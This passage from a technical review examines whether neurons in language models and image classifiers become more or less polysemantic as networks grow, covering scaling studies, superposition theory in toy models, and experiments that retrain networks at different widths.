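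Both could be right about different neurons. The same layer may contain a few detectors for common words and many neurons that share the much larger number of word combinations. But the dead neurons are hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers mix features because they have too few neurons, since a layer that leaves 70 percent of its neurons unused does not seem short of them. Training may be unable to bring these neurons back even if the model could use them, because a dead ReLU neuron receives no learning signal when small changes to its weights leave its output at zero.

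The share of neurons that are polysemantic also depends on whether dead neurons are counted. Suppose a small model has 100 neurons, all of them active, and 50 are polysemantic. A large model has 1,000 neurons, of which 700 are dead and 150 are polysemantic. The polysemantic share falls from 50 to 15 percent if we count every neuron, but it is 50 percent in both models if we count only the active ones.

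Firing rarely and having one function are separate properties of active neurons, and they can even change in opposite directions. A neuron that fires on only one token in 10,000 may respond to both chess openings and insurance law. A neuron for French may fire on every token of a long French novel. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which scored neurons with the same explain-and-simulate method as OpenAI, reports greater interpretability but less sparsity in models trained to switch off their own components.

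### The dispute over whether scale reduces monosemanticity

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposes that larger models perform better because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. This hypothesis is based partly on an experiment with Pythia models of 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers switched off a French neuron in each model, as Gurnee and colleagues had done, and the loss on French again rose less in the larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemantic neurons matter less as models grow.

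The experiment does not show that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. If a small model has one French neuron and a large model has ten, removing one will do less damage in the large model, even though it has more monosemantic neurons and possibly a higher share of them.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a measure of monosemanticity that they could compute cheaply during training, without a list of features. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron should fire rarely but strongly, and defined

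φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here *z* is the neuron's activation on the current input, and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its earlier activations. The score is the squared distance from the mean, in units of the neuron's usual variation.

A simple case shows what this measures. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so when it fires, its score is

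(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p) / p

The score depends only on how often a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on one input in 1,000 scores 999, even if its firings are split evenly between two unrelated topics. A perfectly monosemantic neuron for a common feature, firing on one input in ten, scores 9. The measure therefore has the same weakness as a count of rare firings.

The researchers used the score to discourage monosemantic neurons during training. They proved that just suppressing such a neuron's activation makes the problem worse, so they developed a method meant to make the neuron respond less to the input that triggered it and to make later layers work without it. They reported good results with several kinds of network on language, images and physics simulations. However, a network may benefit from not relying too heavily on any one neuron, regardless of what that neuron represents,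 so better performance after this training does not establish that polysemanticity was the cause. The results also leave open whether scale alone has the same effect.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite recommendation. It compares models using the product of a neuron's bias and the norm of its input weights, which Gurnee and colleagues had proposed as a sign of superposition. A more negative product supposedly means more superposition and less monosemanticity.

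By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, but the 1-billion-parameter model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion models have equally wide layers, so the number of neurons per layer cannot explain the difference between them. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium, while GPT-Neo-2.7B, a larger model from another family, was less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues concluded that monosemanticity has no clear relation to model size, and warned that comparisons between models may be unreliable because the models differ in training data and methods.

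That is a fair objection to Wang and colleagues' reading of the Pythia results, but the universal neurons in GPT-2 suggest that the measure may classify some of the cleanest neurons as mixed. It also cannot be computed for Llama models, which have no biases.

Yan and colleagues studied Llama using a measure they call feature decorrelation. They took a layer's activations on different inputs and computed one minus the cosine similarity of each pair, so the score is high when different inputs produce very different patterns. The score describes the layer as a whole and doesn't show whether individual neurons respond to more than one feature. For example, if one feature produces the activations (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature and the decorrelation is 1. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons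 now respond to both features, but the decorrelation is still 1.

Yan and colleagues found that preference training raised both measures, mainly in earlier layers. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor responses that people preferred over ones they rejected. On Llama-2-7B, decorrelation rose quickly and then fell, a decline they attributed to overfitting. Adding a small penalty on correlated activations slowed the decline and improved the results of preference training. These experiments support the penalty as a training method, but they compare a model with itself before and after fine-tuning, so they provide no evidence about the effect of model size.

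Neither side has shown that monosemanticity helps or harms performance, because each trained networks to change a proxy for monosemanticity that can change while the number of monosemantic neurons stays the same. Their recommendations may be compatible, since a network could benefit both from relying less on a few rarely active neurons and from representing different inputs more distinctly.

### How many neurons a token needs

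The broadest comparison of recent models, which inneratom-ai published in November 2026, covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six are mixture-of-experts models. The study extends a measurement that Tigges and colleagues made on one model by setting all but the most strongly activated neurons to zero. The limit on the rise in loss was 2.9 percent for every model.

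In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent (a ratio of 0.57), while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed on each token therefore grew about 20-fold (36 × 0.57).

Part of this rise comes from larger models having more layers. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The increases were smaller in the other families, partly because the study covered a narrower range of sizes in each.

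| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

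Differences between model families can be larger than the effect of size. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model needs more neurons per token than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing only these two would suggest that the number falls as models grow, although it rises with size within both families.

The results matter for anyone who wants to explain a prediction neuron by neuron, because a large model has many more neurons to consider. But they measure sparsity, which doesn't determine whether neurons are polysemantic. For example, two models with 1,000 neurons each could both need 100 neurons, or 10 percent, on any token. If the first handles ten topics with 100 separate neurons for each, all its neurons are monosemantic. If the second handles 20 topics and every neuron serves two of them, all its neurons are polysemantic.

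In mixture-of-experts models, a component called the router chooses which experts process each token, which complicates the comparison. inneratom-ai called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. In a clustering check on two models, much of this selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens among experts.

If an expert receives only 50 different tokens, its neurons' strongest activations can fall on at most those 50, even if the neurons respond to their input almost at random. It is therefore misleading to compare the score of such a neuron directly with that of a neuron in a dense model, which has to process every token. Counting the expert's neuron as monosemantic is still reasonable when explaining the model's actual behavior, because the router is part of the network. A neuron that never receives Korean text cannot respond to both Korean and something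 else in normal use, whatever it would do if it received such text.

### Neuron splitting

Neuron splitting, in which one neuron in a small model corresponds to several narrower neurons in a larger one, could explain many of these results without any change in the share of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata trained versions of a modified InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and describes a typical case in which a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds. Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion about neurons for capital letters applies the same idea to language models.

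Suppose a small model's car neuron fires on one input in 100, and a larger model replaces it with four neurons that each fire on a different quarter of those inputs. All five neurons are monosemantic, but the larger model looks sparser because each new neuron fires on one input in 400. Removing one of them affects only a quarter of those inputs, so each neuron seems less important, like the French neurons in larger Pythia models. A good explanation also has to be more precise, since "cars" no longer predicts when a particular neuron fires.

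Splitting also makes it hard to match neurons between models. The activations of the original car neuron have a correlation of only about 0.5 with those of each narrower neuron, and the correlation would be 0.32 if there were ten narrower neurons. A researcher who looked for one-to-one matches might conclude that the larger model had no car neuron, although the sum of the narrower neurons would match the original perfectly.

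If splitting mainly makes clean neurons narrower, the largest models need not have a higher share of monosemantic neurons than somewhat smaller ones. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for Qwen3-32B and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These results are consistent with that explanation, but the audits were preliminary, and none of these models is small.

Splitting would reduce polysemanticity if the original neuron was mixed, as when a neuron for cats and cars splits into one for each. Cammarata expects the narrower neurons to be related, because a network with little room uses broader categories. Under the superposition hypothesis, they could be unrelated, because a network with too few neurons combines features that rarely occur together. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the same architecture at several sizes and finding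 the groups of neurons in the large model that correspond to one neuron in the small model. Raters who did not know the groups could then judge whether neurons from the same group are more alike than neurons paired at random.

Such ratings would need some care, because related functions do not always look related. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron could easily mistake "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture. Following neurons through training as well as across model sizes would help catch such cases.

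## What theory predicts when a network gets more neurons

If neurons are polysemantic because a layer has too few of them, adding neurons should reduce polysemanticity. In theoretical models it does, but only if the number of features does not grow too quickly at the same time. The limit on this growth depends on why neurons mix features, which the theories explain differently. Let *n* be the number of features and *m* the number of dimensions in a layer, which are neurons if the layer has a nonlinearity.

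### Sparsity and importance in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data. They chose the features themselves, so they knew exactly what each network had to represent. The input *x* is a list of *n* feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses it into *m* numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = W · x

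y = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Column *i* of W is the network's direction for feature *i*, and *b* is a list of constants. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*. The network could use its one dimension for the first feature and always guess *p* for the second, at an average loss of I · p(1 − p). Or it could give the features the directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur they cancel out, and the network misses both, for an average loss of (1 + I) · p². Sharing is better if

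p < I / (1 + 2I)

Two equally important features should therefore share the dimension if each is present less than a third of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, they should share it only if each is present less than about 8 percent of the time. The ReLU is essential for sharing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, notes that as the two features become sparser, a ReLU can recover almost all the variation in both, while a purely linear readout misses at least half.

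With a second dimension, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero, but only because there is no third feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes the features that exist from those that a network represents. The represented features can have orthogonal directions as long as they do not outnumber the dimensions. If a wider network uses its extra dimensions to represent additional features, its features may have to overlap as much as before.

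The hidden layer in this model has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. To study neurons, the researchers also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that the neurons were monosemantic when features were present often, and that more of them became polysemantic as features became sparser. Both kinds often formed in the same layer.

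A ReLU neuron cannot store one feature as +1 and another as −1, because it outputs zero for the second, but it can still respond to several features. Suppose a layer has four neurons and six features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Each neuron then responds to three features. To read out a feature, the network adds the activations of its two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which turns a negative result into 0. The output is 1 if only that feature is present and 0 if only another one is. With ten neurons, the same scheme can store 45 features, and each neuron responds to nine. Training may not find this scheme, but the example shows that a wider layer can be more polysemantic than a narrow one if there are enough sparse features to fill it.

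The toy models may also explain the effect of depth. Elhage's team had seen that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. The theory predicts this if the features there are very sparse, as the meaning of one particular token would be. The evidence from word combinations in Pythia is consistent with this prediction. Elhage's team thought that superposition and the coexistence of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably carry over to real networks, but they were much less certain about the geometry and the course of training.

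### Capacity, and which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the problem as one of dividing a budget. They defined the capacity of feature *i*, with direction wᵢ, as its squared overlap with itself divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

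A feature that is orthogonal to all others has a whole dimension to itself, so its capacity is 1. Two features in opposite directions each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1) = ½. Three features at 120 degrees to each other have pairwise squared overlaps of ¼, so each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The capacities add up to 1 for the opposite pair and 2 for the three features, which is the number of dimensions each group uses.

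The Cᵢ add up to at most *m*, the number of dimensions. Let G be the matrix of all overlaps, so that Cᵢ = (Gᵢᵢ)² / (G²)ᵢᵢ, and let P be the projection onto the space that the columns of G span. Since PG = G, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Gᵢᵢ)² ≤ Pᵢᵢ · (G²)ᵢᵢ, so Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of P add up to its rank, which is at most *m*.

A network with the lowest possible loss allocates its limited capacity where it reduces the loss most. If two features share dimensions, slightly more capacity for either one must reduce the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one to the other. A feature gets a full dimension if additional capacity beyond that would still reduce the loss more for it than for the other features. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss less than it would for the others.

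Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network with squared activations that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The weight vᵢ is the feature's importance. The solution also depends on the kurtosis *k*, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. Features share dimensions if

2T / (k − 1) < vᵢ < T

where T is whatever threshold makes the capacities add up to *m*. The network ignores features below this range and gives those above it a dimension each. If a feature is present 20 percent of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis is 9, and features share if their importance is between a quarter of T and T. If features are present at least 60 percent of the time, the kurtosis is 3 or less and none of them share.

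As the network gets wider, T falls. Features that had no capacity begin to share dimensions, and features that shared get their own. Whether sharing decreases overall depends on how quickly importance declines from one feature to the next. Suppose five features have a kurtosis of 9 and importances of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With one dimension, the first two features have capacities of 0.78 and 0.22, and the rest have none. With two dimensions, the first has a capacity of 1, and the next two have 0.78 and 0.22. Each added dimension moves this pattern along by one feature, so exactly two features share a dimension until the network has five dimensions and each feature gets its own.

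Adding neurons helps less if importance declines slowly. Suppose it is proportional to 1 divided by a feature's rank, roughly as word frequencies are. With a kurtosis of 9, the range for sharing then covers the features ranked from 1/T to 4/T, which is three quarters of all those the network represents. This proportion stays the same as the network widens, until there are no more features to add. If features are present only 2 percent of the time, the proportion is about 98 percent.

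Capacity does not change when all the features are rotated together, so it does not directly show how many features affect each neuron. Even a feature with its own dimension may be spread over several neurons. Scherlis and colleagues found that when a network uses its whole capacity budget, its features fall into blocks, and each feature interferes only with others in its block. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* often had many small blocks, so with suitable coordinates each neuron would mix only a few features. The network with squared activations had one large block, in which each neuron mixes many features. Scherlis and colleagues concluded that the choice of architecture might offer some control over polysemanticity.

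All these calculations treat features as independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that most work on superposition has assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. Shi and colleagues report that the paper's experiments show correlated features can help to reconstruct each other, and that the directions of these features form clusters and circles instead of spreading as far apart as possible. A neuron shared by such features might look like a detector of one broad category. This would bring the theory closer to Cammarata's expectation that a network with little room groups related things together.

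### Neurons that mix features by chance

Neurons can also mix features in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues described how this happens in the research post *Incidental polysemanticity* and the later workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They studied a network like the first one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but without the constants *b* and with at least as many neurons as features. They trained it on inputs that each contained one feature, and added to the loss an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer.

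At the start, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. If we ignore the other features and a constant factor, a weight *w* belonging to feature *i* changes in size at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) · |w| − λ

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's whole direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, and the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. If ‖wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, weights above 0.1 grow and smaller ones shrink. When ‖wᵢ‖² reaches 0.98, only weights above 0.5 still grow. In the end, one neuron represents the whole feature, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start. Noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

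Two features collide if the same neuron wins for both. For any given pair, the chance of this is 1/*m*, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950 / 1,000, or about 5, even though nine tenths of the neurons are unnecessary.

Only about half of these collisions last, because the two features' winning weights must have opposite signs. The ReLU at the output then removes the unwanted signal, and both features stay on the neuron. If the signs match, each feature also triggers the other's output, and the resulting error pushes the weaker feature off the neuron. The expected number of polysemantic neurons at the end of training is therefore about n(n − 1)/4m, or 2.5 in the example. The researchers tested this formula with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, a range over which it predicts a decline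 from about 64 polysemantic neurons to 4. The results followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate.

Because the formula contains the square of the number of features, eliminating collisions takes a great many neurons. To bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one, a layer needs about 2,500 neurons for 100 features and 25 million for 10,000. As the layer widens, the share of polysemantic neurons falls faster than their number. In the widest network tested, 4 of the 4,096 neurons were polysemantic, or 0.1 percent, but most of the neurons represented no features. Among the roughly 250 that represented at least one, the share was 1.6 percent.

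The network never saw two features at once, which matters because features with weights of +1 and −1 on the same neuron cancel out when both occur. The network then misses both, so training on such inputs would give it a reason to separate them. The researchers considered their assumption fairly realistic, since most unrelated features seldom occur together, but they had not tested how often features would have to occur together for the effect to disappear.

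The polysemantic neurons in this model are also unusual in that one feature is always on the positive pole and the other on the negative pole, so anyone who counts poles separately, as Cammarata does, would find no polysemantic neurons. A neuron in an MLP block with ReLU could not store a feature on its negative pole, so the factor of ¼ should not carry over to such neurons. The dependence on the square of the number of features might still carry over, because it comes from the number of pairs that can collide by chance.

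### Larger networks may also learn more features

A wider network usually has more features to represent, because larger models learn rarer features and split broad ones into narrower ones. The table shows how many polysemantic neurons the formula n²/4m predicts at different layer widths, and what share of all neurons they make up.

| Neurons | 1,000 features at every width | Features double when neurons quadruple | As many features as neurons |
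|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 250 (25%) | 250 (25%) |
| 4,000 | 63 (1.6%) | 250 (6.3%) | 1,000 (25%) |
| 16,000 | 16 (0.1%) | 250 (1.6%) | 4,000 (25%) |

If the number of features grows with the square root of the number of neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons stays the same, so their share of all neurons falls. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, that share does not fall. An experiment that finds neurons are less polysemantic in wider networks on a small, fixed task may therefore be a poor guide to language models, which have practically unlimited rare features to learn.

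*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used a similar toy model to explain why larger language models have lower loss. The model's features differed in frequency, and weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, controlled the amount of superposition. With strong weight decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, and the loss came from the features it left out. With negative weight decay, which pushes weak directions to grow, it represented all the features in overlapping directions. A network of a given width could therefore have little superposition or a lot, depending on how it was trained.

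When the network represented everything, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. The reason is geometric. If *n* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. For 50,000 features, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, this minimum is 0.0013 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.0006 in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL. The features are just as much in superposition in the larger model, but any two of them interfere about half as much.

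Liu and colleagues also found that the number of features with long, nearly orthogonal directions was about m²/2. If this holds generally, doubling a network's width makes room for four times as many well-represented features, or twice as many per dimension. Greater width would then increase superposition while reducing interference.

The researchers compared these predictions with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This does not prove that superposition is responsible, because wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers. Shi and colleagues also consider the link empirical and its mechanism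 not yet established.

The result also concerns the number of dimensions in the residual stream, not the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into predictions. They found strong evidence that language models use superposition in this matrix, but they did not examine MLP neurons.

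### The residual stream or the MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer uses something like superposition to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress features.

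One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do, because all the layers write to the same stream while each MLP block has its own neurons. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons write to 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. GPT-2 XL has four times as many layers and 192 neurons per dimension. Adding layers makes the stream more crowded without reducing the number of neurons available to each layer.

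Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. A neuron that reads a feature from the stream also picks up small signals from overlapping features. If features also shared neurons, the neurons' outputs would add further errors to what the next layer reads. A network could use some of its neurons to correct these errors, but she thinks the losses would probably outweigh the gains.

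Her last reason is empirical. VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, splits a model's weights into components, and it found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This is suggestive, but it depends on VPD finding nearly all the components. If it misses those that the model rarely uses, where superposition is most useful, the true number could exceed the number of neurons.

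The strongest argument against Linsefors comes from mathematical work on computation in superposition, which shows that a layer can compute many more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with 1,000 neurons must detect every possible pair among 100 inputs, or 4,950 pairs. Each neuron is connected to ten randomly chosen inputs and outputs the number of these that are present, minus 1, or zero if that is negative. For any pair, about nine neurons are connected to both inputs, and the next layer can average their outputs. If just those two inputs are present, the average is 1. If one of them is present along with one input from outside the pair, the average is about 0.08. Each neuron helps detect 45 different pairs, so it is highly polysemantic.

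*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a single MLP layer can perform this task, called the universal AND, when few inputs are present at once. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Adler and Shavit, shows that for a broad class of tasks, computing F features takes at least about √(F log F) neurons, and gives a construction that comes close to this minimum. For a million features, the minimum is about 4,500 neurons, ignoring a constant factor.

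These results show that computing with shared neurons is possible, but Linsefors's claim is about what trained transformers do. The example also illustrates her concern about noise, since the errors of 0.08 add up when more inputs are present and the next layer receives them. Computing is also harder than storing. Shi and colleagues explain that for certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

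Experiments with trained toy networks have given mixed results. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained on the universal AND developed a dense circuit, with each neuron shared across many features. The network read out its answers in a similar way even when its first layer had fixed random weights. However, the researchers do not expect such a tidy circuit, with weights that take only two values, to appear outside toy models. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a different network, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its apparent advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task and vanished when the researchers removed it.

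Factual knowledge is another possible counterexample, since language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) showed how to write facts directly into an MLP block without training. Storing F facts this way takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the best possible rate. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights. If the constant factor were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the block could store about 262,000 facts, or 85 per neuron.

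Storing more facts than neurons does not always require polysemantic neurons. Suppose ten neurons each recognize a country and promote everything connected with it, and ten more each recognize a type of question, such as which city is the capital, and promote answers of that type. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" is the only answer that both the France neuron and the capital neuron promote. These 20 monosemantic neurons can answer 100 questions, but only because the facts form a regular pattern. The F log F rate applies to arbitrary facts, where knowing some answers does not help with the others. A layer with thousands of neurons could store hundreds of thousands of such facts only if each neuron helped recall many of them.

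Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) agree with Linsefors about the residual stream but not about neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they looked for unwanted connections that arise because features have to pass through the narrow residual stream. They also describe neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context.

The two positions imply different effects of width. If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, widening the MLP blocks should reduce it even if the residual stream stays the same length, provided the network does not use the new neurons for new features. If Linsefors is right, any neuron polysemanticity in a network near full capacity must have another cause, and the extra neurons would mostly be used for additional computation. Comparing GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL cannot show which position is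 right, because the MLP blocks and the residual stream widen by the same factor.

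## Experiments that retrain the same network at different widths

Researchers have retrained a toy network and two image classifiers with different numbers of neurons, isolating the effect of width with varying strictness. In the toy network and in AlexNet, adding neurons produced more interpretable ones, up to a limit. In InceptionV1, Nick Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and reports that the 10 neurons were broader but not arbitrary mixtures.

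### A toy network with an adjustable layer

In the first network of *Toy Models of Superposition*, changing the width of the hidden layer also changes how tightly the network compresses its features. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, separated width from compression. They created 512 artificial features, each present in one in 64 inputs, so about eight are present at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers. The network receives only these numbers and has to reconstruct all 512 features, using one layer of ReLU neurons and a linear readout. The researchers could then vary the number of neurons from 16 to more than 1,000 without changing the input or the task.

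Because they knew every feature, they could switch on one at a time and compute for each neuron

r = highest activation for any feature / sum of activations over all features

A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to two scores 0.5, however many other features there are. The class selectivity index would be close to 1 in both cases. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only if *r* was above 0.999, so a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.002 for another would not qualify.

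They first trained networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, and varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that fell just short of the threshold. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, most of which fired for more than half of the 512 features. A layer can therefore have more neurons than features, perform as well as possible on its task and still have many polysemantic neurons. This complicates every experiment on width, because a learning rate that leads a narrow network to one kind of solution may lead a wide network to another.

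Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had slightly positive ones. A negative bias is useful because the compression makes features interfere with each other. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, so if a neuron reads one feature's direction, seven other active features will together shift its input by about 0.2 up or down. A negative bias keeps the neuron from activating until the signal is clearly larger than this noise. In one network that Jermyn and colleagues examined closely, the monosemantic neurons began to respond only when their feature's strength passed about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

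The researchers then used this to steer training. They started all biases near −1, so no neuron fired at first. Silent ReLU neurons receive no learning signal, so the researchers used weight decay to pull the biases slowly toward zero until neurons began to fire, then turned the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. The method worked about as well as the best activation penalty they tried. It was less reliable on a harder task, recovering the absolute values of hidden features, where it also needed slow bias decay or a high learning rate. On that task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

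### What more neurons changed

As Jermyn and colleagues increased the number of neurons, the loss fell until there were as many neurons as features, then barely improved. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after that point, but their share of the layer peaked at one neuron per feature. Some decline is expected in wider layers because there are only 512 features. If each had exactly one monosemantic neuron, these neurons would make up half of a layer of 1,024 and a quarter of a layer of 2,048. A second neuron for the same feature lets the network estimate the feature's strength more accurately, but the benefit is small. The researchers also suspected that the widest networks would have become more monosemantic with longer training. When some features were much rarer than others, new monosemantic neurons continued to appear long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, apparently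 because the network was still learning the rarest features.

The effect of monosemanticity on loss also changed with width. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks initialized with negative biases, which were more monosemantic, to more polysemantic networks of the same size. With 16 to 128 neurons, the loss was the same. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did better. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons for its task.

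Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, whose size grew with the length of the input. There were 33 such neurons for inputs of 32 numbers, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together they compute a nearly linear function that slightly raises the estimate for every feature in proportion to its apparent strength. A linear function of 64 inputs needs only about 64 neurons, so adding more brings no benefit.

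The second exception occurs when many features are present at once. In networks with 1,024 neurons, monosemantic neurons almost disappeared when each input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. The networks still had two neurons for every feature, but the compressed input no longer contained enough information to tell the features apart exactly, and adding neurons cannot restore that information.

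Each neuron in this network has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons also doubles the number of multiplications but barely reduces the loss. The researchers tried to save computation by removing connections at random before training, but even modest cuts raised the loss so much that an ordinary narrower network performed better with the same amount of computation.

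### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues had already run a similar experiment on a real image classifier in 2017, when they widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and trained the network to recognize scenes. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but many more units in the widened layer matched a labelled concept, and these units covered many more distinct concepts. The longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds a network in which every convolutional layer except the first was three times as wide. That network was about half a percentage point more accurate than the standard one, and the number of distinct concepts rose in every widened layer.

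The gain then leveled off. Networks with 1,024 and 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer did not detect significantly more concepts than the one with 768. Bau and colleagues say that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognizing scenes may not require more. The limit may also come from Broden, their list of labeled concepts. Once a layer has detectors for most of the Broden concepts that AlexNet can learn, further detectors will not raise the count, because they will either duplicate existing ones or respond to things that Broden does not contain.

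Bau and colleagues changed more than AlexNet's width. They also removed its fully connected layers, so the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer fed straight into the scene classifier. That may push units toward detecting objects that distinguish scenes, whatever the width. The additional units also gave each concept more chances of a match, as with ResNet-152. Luck in training is a less likely explanation, because three standard AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors.

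The experiment provides even less evidence about the share of mixed neurons. The share of detectors would have risen in the wider layer only if their number had more than tripled. Between 768 and 2,048 units, the number of distinct concepts per unit must have fallen substantially. The count also includes units that respond to other things. The result shows that a wider layer represents a greater variety of concepts in single units, which could happen with or without a decline in polysemanticity.

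### Shrinking InceptionV1

Cammarata reports that his repaired InceptionV1 was largely readable at every size across a 300-fold range in the number of weights, with broader neurons in the smaller versions. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, so if he varied only the width, and by the same factor in every layer, the largest version had about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest.

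高 describes the harder test, in which Cammarata reduced the block mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He chose a network without a residual stream, so no information could bypass the narrowed block. Later layers therefore received only ten numbers for each position in the image.

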